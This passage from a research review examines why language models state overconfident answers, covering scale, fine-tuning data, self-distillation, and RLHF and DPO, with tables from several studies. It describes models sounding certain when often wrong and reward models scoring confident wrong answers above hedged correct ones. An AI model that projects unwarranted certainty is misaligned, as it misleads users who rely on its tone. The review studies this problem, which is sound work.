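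The lack of correlation is limited evidence against the explanation. Accuracy depends on training data and architecture as well as size, so pooling different model families could hide a trend within one of them. Most of the base models also had so little calibration error that larger models had little room to improve. But this low error is itself evidence against the explanation, which predicts that the smallest models should have a large calibration error.

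Size plausibly helped on MMLU because of the question format. Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier work found calibration improving with scale on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to a letter. The model has to connect each letter with the text of its option, and small base models may be poor at this even when they could answer the question in words. The improvement with scale would then come from larger models handling the format better. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving the same models the same questions with and without letters.

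### Stated confidence at different sizes

Post-trained models asked to state their confidence do have a lower ECE when they are larger. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model gave an answer letter and a whole-number confidence on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA. The results for Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge were:

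| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.834 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.875 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.979 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.922 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.941 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, so the fourth column is roughly the mean stated confidence. It is high at every size and slightly higher in the larger models. ECE fell by 0.47 from the smallest model to the largest because accuracy rose by 0.58, not because stated confidence fell. Across the study, every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets of questions. Shen concludes that accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence.

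A lower ECE of this kind holds only on easy questions. The 14-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.023 on ARC-Challenge but 0.129 on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy dropped to 78.5%. A user who assumed the ARC-Challenge figure applied to all questions would trust the model too much on harder ones.

The fifth column of the table is evidence against limited capacity as the cause. Shen applied Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each stated confidence by one number and adds another. Shen fitted both numbers on 200 separate questions. The correction reduced the smallest model's ECE from 0.497 to 0.022, slightly below the largest model's corrected ECE. If the right confidence were too complicated for a small model to compute, two numbers would not have been enough. However, the correction depended on graded answers from the same task, which the model never had, so the small model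 may still have lacked information about its own accuracy.

The correction left AUROC unchanged. AUROC rose with size across the larger Qwen models, so scale seems to have improved discrimination a little. But the improvement was inconsistent, as Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly and had an AUROC of only 0.509.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, extended the range to 32 billion parameters. They trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion parameters upwards by self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model given extra help, such as a worked demonstration. After this training, the mean stated confidence was close to 1.0 at every size. They also compared leading commercial and open models on science questions, and almost all were overconfident.

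Zhang and colleagues call this pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", but the name is misleading. If stated confidence stays near 1.0, the calibration error is about 1 minus accuracy, so it shrinks as larger models get more answers right. Their results are better evidence that scale leaves stated confidence unchanged than that it makes calibration worse.

Their other experiment tests the capacity explanation more directly. They kept the distillation method but changed the confidence in the training examples to the share of the model's own attempts that had succeeded. Mean stated confidence then rose and fell with accuracy across model sizes, and calibration improved even in the model with 0.6 billion parameters. A model that small can evidently learn to state much more realistic confidence if its training examples do so.

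### Comparisons at equal accuracy

Accuracy distorts these comparisons, so a fairer test would use large and small models that are equally accurate. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) attempted one in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 (14B). They measured confidence with a probe, a single linear layer that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. This is not one of the four standard kinds of confidence. They trained the probe on easy questions, on which every model was more than 90% accurate.

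They then applied the probes to science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept only the 780 questions that all three models got right and the 656 that all three got wrong, so each model had an accuracy of 54.3%. On these questions, larger models had higher (worse) Brier scores, whereas on the full set they had lower ones. Yang and colleagues found similar reversals when they matched models for accuracy by reweighting.

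The reversal does not establish that larger models are worse calibrated. Hager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their selection probably keeps questions that are easy for all three models or too hard for any of them. It removes questions that a strong model can answer and a weak one can't, where better self-knowledge would be most useful. The three models also come from different companies, so size is only one of many differences between them.

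The probes themselves may be responsible for the trend. A probe trained on questions that a model nearly always gets right has few examples of failure to learn from, and a stronger model produces even fewer. When Hager and colleagues instead trained probes on deliberately degraded versions of the models and applied them to the originals, the Brier score stayed roughly stable across sizes. This suggests that the larger models still contained information about their own errors, which the first probes had not learned to detect.

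### Randomness in long texts

These tests all concern answers to questions. Models are miscalibrated in a different way when they generate long texts, and larger models are only slightly better in this respect. Cao and colleagues studied entropy calibration, which compares a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the average negative log probability that the model gives to text it has generated, and log loss is the same average for text written by people. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal, so its own writing is as unpredictable to it as human writing is.

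The yes-or-no example from the previous section shows how entropy and log loss relate to ordinary calibration. If "yes" is the next word 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, entropy and log loss are both 0.61. If the model gives it 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33 and log loss rises to 0.76. Entropy below log loss is therefore a sign of overconfidence, and entropy above log loss is a sign of underconfidence. In generated text, too little entropy tends to produce repetition, and too much produces incoherence.

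Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, and let them continue each one for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from one token to the next, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising. This happens because a model learns to continue human text but has to continue its own text when generating. Each slightly odd token makes the context less like the training data, and the errors build up.

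Cao and colleagues summarized the effect of size with a scaling exponent. If the exponent is b, multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the calibration error by 10^b. For prose, the exponent was about −0.05, so a model ten times as large has an error only 11% smaller. For code it was about −0.3, which cuts the error in half. Error fell somewhat faster with size in newer model families, where the exponent for prose was about −0.13, than in older ones, where it was roughly zero. They suspect this is because developers of the newer families used cleaner and less varied text late in training, but most of those developers have not published their training data.

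To explain the difference between prose and code, the researchers used a simple model of rare words. Suppose that the word of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that rare words make up less of the text. A model memorizes m words of training text and then generates words with the frequencies it saw. If it happens to produce a word that it saw only once, it has too little experience of what follows and derails into nearly random output. The chance of this at each step is the share of the training text made up of singletons, the same quantity that sets the limit on birthday errors. For large m, it is proportional to

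m^(1/α − 1)

A thousand times more text makes derailment ten times less likely when α is 1.5 (an exponent of −0.33), but only halves the likelihood when α is 1.11 (an exponent of −0.10). As α approaches 1, more text hardly helps, because it keeps introducing new words that occur once. Cao and colleagues measured α at 1.5 for the code, 1.11 for the stories and 0.92 for Wikipedia, so the formula correctly predicts faster improvement for code.

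The agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only three datasets. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires α to be greater than 1, so it doesn't strictly apply to the Wikipedia text. It describes the effect of the amount of training text, whereas the Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same text. The derailment account is a reasonable guess about why the problem persists, and an experiment that varied the amount of text independently of model size would test it better.

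Even if the account is right, it does not explain overconfidence. The base models were too random, which is underconfidence in this sense. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises log loss and lowers entropy, so much that the largest tuned models have too little entropy. The change from underconfidence to overconfidence therefore came with post-training rather than with size.

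## Training examples as the source of overconfidence

If overconfidence first appears during post-training, the examples used then are an obvious possible cause. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Because this is a proper loss, anyone who blames the examples has to explain how it can produce an overconfident model. The usual answer is that a proper loss calibrates a model to its training data, and those data can misrepresent what the model knows.

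Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions whose answers people have looked up. Every answer is correct and contains no hedging, but the model could have answered only 600 of the questions on its own. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the style of the examples, so it learns to answer every question without hedging, including those it gets wrong. This tone misleads users who take it as a sign of confidence.

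The argument is weaker for the words that name the answer, because the loss penalizes a model for giving its answers more probability than their match with the training examples justifies. But the loss doesn't penalize a confident tone on a question the model can't answer, because the example has the same tone. Training examples should therefore harm the calibration of hedges and stated confidence more than that of answer-token or sampled-answer confidence, unless developers select the examples in a way that makes the model's own answers look right too often.

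### Example answers without hedges

If a model had learned from its training examples to always sound confident, it would state high confidence on easy and hard questions alike. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Each table cell gives accuracy, then mean stated confidence, in percent.

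| Model | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82.2, 49.2 | 64.1, 48.2 | 70.8, 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 82.2, 90.4 | 68.4, 91.8 | 75.9, 91.1 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 80.1, 76.6 | 59.6, 84.9 | 57.4, 47.9 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 83.4, 93.8 | 59.7, 91.5 | 69.2, 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 80.6, 49.6 | 71.8, 59.8 | 85.2, 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 81.6, 60.4 | 71.7, 68.7 | 82.5, 39.0 |

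The tuned Llama and Mistral models fit the prediction. Their stated confidence is between 90% and 94% on all three sets, while their accuracy ranges from 60% to 83%. Qwen2.5 does not fit, because its stated confidence stays below its accuracy even after tuning. Higher confidence can also improve calibration. The base Llama model was so underconfident on ARC-Easy that tuning cut the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.330 to 0.085. And the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the examples, since the tuned Llama and Qwen models had also been through preference training.

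A more direct test is to change the hedges in the examples. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had finished chat models answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. For each answer, they calculated the share of samples that did not contradict it, a variant of sampled-answer confidence. They then had another model rewrite the answer with a hedge that matched this share, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "certain" above 0.90, and fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

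The score measures how well the hedges matched the consistency of the samples. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other question sets, where the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets. The models evidently contained usable information about their own consistency that their ordinary answers did not express, and a few hours of training on hedged examples was enough to get their answers to express it.

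This score compares hedges with consistency rather than the truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and calls it certain gets a perfect score. However, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, measured calibration and found that fine-tuning on answers labelled with the model's own confidence produced well-calibrated hedges, particularly for answers that make a single claim. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models hedge poorly under default prompts and improve with fine-tuning, but that explicit prompting also helps.

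These experiments show that training on hedged examples can correct a model's overconfident tone. They are weaker evidence that unhedged examples caused the overconfidence, because the models had already finished post-training. If annotators disliked hedges, preference training could have removed them instead.

### Answers the model has not learned

Fine-tuning examples can also contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) includes the question "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer was Hubbard County, but the base model guessed places such as Louisiana and New Mexico. Training on the correct answer teaches the model this fact, but it may also teach the model to name a specific place when it has no basis for choosing one.

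Gekhman and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old. They counted a fact as unknown if the base model never produced it across ten prompts, taking one top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared only as it learned them. With half the examples unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% once the model had memorized the whole set. Across all the runs, a linear formula fitted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

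accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

In the most extreme case, the model memorized a training set of only unknown facts. It then correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions for which the base model's top answer had always been correct, compared with 98.4% after training on well-known facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data.

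Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same effect with invented biographies, which let them fully control what each model had seen. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as a person's university. When the answers for one attribute were all new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on questions about real entities. The researchers repeated key experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

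Both studies measured accuracy, but lower accuracy produces overconfidence only if confidence does not fall with it. It therefore matters what a model does when it does not know the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that it falls back on the typical response to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. That guess gives the lowest loss when the model cannot use the question to predict the answer.

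They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions. When the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers spread evenly over A to D, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached 0.25 for each letter. When the unfamiliar examples were selected so that their answers were all B or C, the probabilities approached 0.5 for each of those two letters. On test questions with evenly spread answers, the first model would be calibrated when it guesses, but the second would have a confidence of 0.5 and be right only 25% of the time. Training on unfamiliar facts can therefore make answer-token confidence too high if the selection of examples is biased, but it doesn't always do so.

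With open-ended trivia questions, the model's fallback was to invent an answer. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers in unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know", and the model then gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them regardless of familiarity, the model abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The training data therefore has to express doubt specifically on the questions that the model cannot answer.

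Gekhman and colleagues also tried this relabelling. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer fell with longer training. But it correctly answered only 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it abstained on some questions it could have got right.

### Evidence that familiar examples do more harm

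In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured confidence directly and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, into known and unknown. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known, and measured confidence as the probability of the model's answer. ECE rose with the share of known examples. The pattern recurred with three other models and on other tasks, including open-ended medical questions.

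The reason is that on known examples, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. On unknown examples, the two rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known examples gave even its wrong answers an average confidence above 85%, and its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown examples.

Cross-entropy loss can explain overconfidence because a model that already gets a training example right can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Selecting training questions that the model can already answer probably makes the overconfidence worse. The model's answers to these questions are nearly always right, so a confidence close to 1 is calibrated for them. On new questions, where the model is right perhaps 80% of the time, the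 same confidence is far too high.

Selecting only familiar examples thus misrepresents the model's knowledge, even though each example is true and the model already knows it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest filtering out facts the model doesn't know to prevent hallucination, and note that the developers of Llama 3 aligned their examples with what the model knew from pretraining. If Wang and colleagues are right, such filtering could make the model's answers more accurate but its probabilities less calibrated.

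The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different outcomes, and perhaps also different tasks. A science question that the model first got wrong may teach it something useful for the next one, whereas nobody can infer an obscure birthplace from other birthplaces. Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps all the data but penalizes high confidence only on examples the model already knows. One version reduced ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Applying the penalty to all examples, or to a random selection, gave worse results.

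### Synthetic data with little variety

Developers often use one model to write the training examples for another. Suppose the first model would answer a yes-or-no question with "yes" 70% of the time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 84%. A second model trained on those samples with cross-entropy learns the 84%, so it is calibrated to its training data but more confident than the first model. If a developer samples from the second model at the same temperature to train a third, "yes" rises to 97%. If the developer had instead kept only the first model's most common answer, the second model would have learned to answer "yes" 100% of the time.

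This is the only proposed mechanism that directly predicts overconfidence in sampled answers, but the evidence for it is thin. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that synthetic data from several sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's output. They studied diversity, safeguards and models' preference for their own text, not calibration. Zhu and colleagues measured calibration when they compared machine-written with human-written examples, but the two sets also differed in ways other than variety.

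If narrow data caused both a loss of variety and overconfidence, the two should at least vary together. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer and measured how much their wording overlapped. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the tuned model's explanations were more alike and its answer probabilities had a higher ECE. But larger losses of variety did not always come with larger increases in ECE. Variety fell most for Mistral on ARC-Easy, where ECE rose by only 0.018, and it fell about half as much for Mistral on CommonsenseQA, where ECE rose by 0.101. Variety of wording is also a poor measure of variety of answers, because a model can explain the same answer in many ways.

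### A teacher with more information than the student

Zhang and colleagues studied a form of self-distillation in which the student writes a response and states its confidence. The teacher is a copy of the student with extra help, such as a worked solution. It assigns its own probabilities to the tokens of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the student can solve 40% of a set of problems alone and 95% with the worked solutions. A teacher that has the solutions and states 95% confidence is calibrated. The student learns to state 95% as well, even though it has to work without the solutions.

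Zhang and colleagues express this in terms of two probabilities. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of success on question x, and μ_T(x, z) its chance when it also has the help z. Developers choose help that raises the chance of success, so

average of [μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

and confidence that is right for the teacher is too high for the student. The help also makes the teacher's responses less varied. If A is the response, X the question and Z the help, then

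H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

where H is entropy and I is the information that the help provides about the response. Training the student to match the teacher therefore pushes it towards less varied responses too.

The inequality follows almost immediately from the assumption that the help is useful. Another of their results is that the best estimate of the teacher's chance of success, given only the question, is the student's own chance. That holds only if the help isn't selected for being useful, and a student that learned this estimate would then be calibrated. In their account, the overconfidence therefore comes from selecting helpful material, not from the difference in information alone.

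Their correction puts the student's own success rate in place of the stated confidence, in both the student's response and the teacher's material. A program estimates that rate by checking several attempts at each question (eight were enough). The targets for the reasoning and answer stay essentially the same. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Task and training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
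|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before distillation | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Science, standard distillation | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 |
| Science, corrected confidence | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.266 |
| Tool use, before distillation | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 |
| Tool use, standard distillation | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.321 |
| Tool use, corrected confidence | 70.6% | 0.699 | 0.228 |

The comparison between standard and corrected distillation is the best controlled evidence that training targets determine stated confidence, because the two use the same model, questions and loss and differ mainly in the number in the targets. The correction also improved discrimination. In the tool-use task, it raised the chance that a correct response had strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one from 0.085 to 0.555. The first figure is low because nearly every response had the same confidence after standard distillation.

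The evidence that the teacher's advantage caused the overconfidence is less convincing. Qwen3-8B was already overconfident by 0.59 on the science questions before distillation. Distillation raised its stated confidence, as the theory predicts, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap shrank to 0.48. Standard distillation seems to preserve existing overconfidence and raise stated confidence a little. It also uses a different loss from cross-entropy, so any harm it does is not purely an effect of the data. The correction also gives the model checked results that ordinary training examples don't contain.

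### Tracing stated confidence to training texts

Another approach is to look for the training texts that taught a model to state its confidence as it does. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) present TracVC, a method for models whose training data are public. They ask a model a question, then ask for the probability that its answer is correct.

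TracVC next searches the training data for two groups of ten texts. The content-related group shares words with the question and answer, and the confidence-related group shares words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words.

To estimate each text's influence, the researchers calculate a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's input embeddings would make that text more probable. They calculate a second gradient for the whole exchange in which the model stated its confidence. The influence score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. A high score means that a small training step on the text would also make the exchange more probable.

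Each question gives 100 pairs, each with one content-related text and one confidence-related text. Xia and colleagues count the pairs in which the content-related text has the higher score and divide by the number in which it has the lower score. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that the model bases its confidence more on relevant material than on general examples of how people express certainty.

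Across five question sets, the ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B and 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, which means the content-related text won about 44% of the comparisons for the larger model and 59% for the smaller one. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate expressions of certainty without learning when they are justified. Later post-training stages had no consistent effect. DPO or RLVR raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and a Llama 3.1 model, but not for either OLMo2 model.

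The method gives weak support for that interpretation. Gradient similarity is correlational, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can poorly predict what happens when a model is retrained. The result also depends on how they summarize the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the average score was higher for the content-related texts, although the ratio favoured the others.

As a check, they left the model's stated probability out of the exchange, and the ratios hardly changed, at 0.75 and 1.41. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also raises a further doubt. If the ratio is nearly the same without the stated probability, it probably reflects the wording of the question, answer and request more than whatever led the model to state 95% rather than 60%.

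The word-based search could also miss the examples most likely to cause overconfidence. Thousands of unhedged answers might teach a model to sound certain, but the search would not place them in the confidence-related group because they contain no words such as "confidence" or "probability".

### Experiments that remove data

Testing whether certain texts cause overconfidence requires training the same model with and without them. Xia and colleagues did not retrain any model without the texts their method identified. Existing removal experiments concern known and unknown facts, and most measured only accuracy.

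Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from their fine-tuning sets. This made almost no difference to accuracy when training stopped at the best point, but it prevented most of the loss from training longer. Dang and colleagues replaced part of the data on one attribute with unknown facts and either kept or removed the remaining known ones. Without the known facts, accuracy dropped sharply even when there were few unknown ones. Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy, so the harm depends on the mixture and order of the examples as well as on the unknown facts themselves.

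Only Wang and colleagues report how removing training examples affected calibration. Deleting 25% of the known examples improved ECE on ARC-Challenge but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Deletion also made the training sets smaller, unlike their comparison of different proportions, so it is a less clean test of their explanation.

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for hedging, which would involve training one base model on two versions of the same instruction data, one with hedges that match the model's knowledge and one without them. The effect of the confidence-related texts is also untested. Retraining a model from scratch without them would be very expensive, but OLMo's post-training data are public, so researchers could at least repeat its fine-tuning without the examples that mention confidence.

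## Human preference rewards as a cause

Preference training replaces the cross-entropy loss with an objective based on which responses people prefer. Researchers who attribute overconfidence to this stage often conflate two mechanisms. One is sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on the highest-reward answers, even if the reward model scores hedged and confident wording equally. The other is a reward model that gives confident wording higher scores, which trains the language model to sound sure. Sharpening should mainly raise confidence as measured by answer-token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers, while rewarding confident wording should mainly affect hedging and stated confidence.

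### How reward training sharpens probabilities

RLHF, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known solution to this problem. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), where r is the reward. A divergence is lowest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so the best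 possible model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where y is a response to prompt x and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, to 4.43, while the second stays at 0.4. Dividing both by their sum gives probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. Neither answer expresses confidence, so a preference for confident wording plays no part.

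Developers usually fit reward models so that a reward difference of 1 means raters choose the better response 73% of the time. In the example, a 60% probability and a 73% majority therefore combine to give 92%. With β at 1, the result would still be 80%, higher than either. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it occurs even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With no penalty, even a 51% majority would make the model always give the majority's answer.

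Sharper probabilities are not necessarily overconfident, because the reward may contain information about which answer is right. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model's probability as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of new evidence. Suppose the reference model is calibrated on many questions like the one above, so its accuracy and its confidence are both 60%. On each question the reward model favours one of the two answers by 1, independently of which answer the reference model prefers. The result depends on how often the reward model favours the right one:

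| Reward model favours the right answer | Accuracy after training | Mean confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.87 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.88 |
| 88% | 88% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.88 |

Confidence hardly changes from row to row because it depends on the size of the reward difference and on β. The model is calibrated when the reward model is right 88% of the time, because odds of 88 to 12 match the factor of 7.39. It is overconfident with a less accurate reward model and underconfident with a perfect one. Sharpening therefore causes overconfidence when training gives the reward more weight than its accuracy justifies. This is a risk with human preferences because raters may like a response without being able to check it.

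### Evidence that the objective matters

DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF, but it also tends to sharpen the model's output distribution further. It uses β × log(π/π_ref) as the reward and lowers its loss by widening the reward margin between the preferred and rejected responses. If the data contain only one preference label for each pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

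*The Alignment Paradox* tested a version of DPO that caps this margin. In multi-epoch training of Mistral 7B, the cap reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO, or 850 fewer errors on 22,267 factual questions. An answer counted as high-confidence if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Because the cap changes the loss and not what raters prefer, this is good evidence for sharpening. But the cap is designed to stay inactive in ordinary training and take effect only in longer training, so the result is weak evidence about a single pass over the data.

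*Know When You're Wrong* used no human judgments to build its DPO preference pairs. The preferred responses were the labels used for SFT, and the rejected responses were random wrong labels or, for open-ended questions, empty strings. The SFT model's token probabilities were well calibrated, and the DPO model's were worse. Raters' dislike of hedging therefore cannot explain the difference. However, the DPO model also saw rejected responses that the SFT model did not, so the two models differ in slightly more than their training objective.

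### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where a model virtually ignores minority preferences. If the reference model already gives one of two responses a probability close to 1, the formula keeps that probability close to 1 unless the reward difference is very large. In their tests on Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses were often near 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are part of the cause, because the probability of a response shrinks with every added token.

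Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, used preference collapse to explain poor calibration. In their account, a model trained on pairs learns to favour the preferred response by more than the share of people who prefer it. The habit then carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. They measured answer-token confidence in four models, on a mixture of MMLU and two other question sets:

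| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 63.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 62.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 43.4% |

These figures show that the models were overconfident, but not that preference collapse was the cause. A direct test would measure how far each model's preference for one response over another exceeds the size of the human majority, then check whether models with a larger excess have a higher ECE. The 2025 study reports no such comparison. Its remedy, further fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with answers, cut the ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065, but it could have done so even if preference collapse wasn't the cause.

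The choice of models also weakens the argument. Xiao and colleagues picked these four partly because they were notably miscalibrated, and left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. They describe Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers are known for training it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations users had shared. If so, Vicuna became overconfident without any preference training.

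### Raters and reward models that penalize hedging

The preference for confident wording comes more directly from the data. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models from the now-obsolete GPT-3 family to answer questions and signal their certainty. The base model and the fine-tuned model used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2's chat models differed from its base models in the same way.

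Zhou and colleagues then searched four public preference datasets for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The raters therefore marked down hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty. Removing hedges is enough to make a model sound confident. In a separate experiment, participants relied on answers with neither kind of expression nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty.

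These differences are small, and the hedged texts may also have been worse answers, since writers hedge more when they know less. Sharpening could still turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters choose the unhedged version of otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With β at 0.1, a model that originally hedged half its answers would hedge 12% of them at the optimum.

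Reward models penalize hedges more strongly than we would expect from the datasets. Zhou and colleagues had a reward model from the OpenAssistant project score the openings of answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They kept the question and answer fixed and added only the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so differences in answer quality cannot explain their results.

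All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. When only the correct answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on these scores would sometimes receive a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias by changing the reward models' internal activations. They averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and removed the resulting direction from each new activation. The corrected reward models preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they ranked them incorrectly. This suggests that the reward models contained some information about when a hedge was justified, which the general penalty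 on hedging had hidden. But Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the corrected rewards, so their results cannot show how much of the bias a language model inherits.

### Reward models and stated confidence

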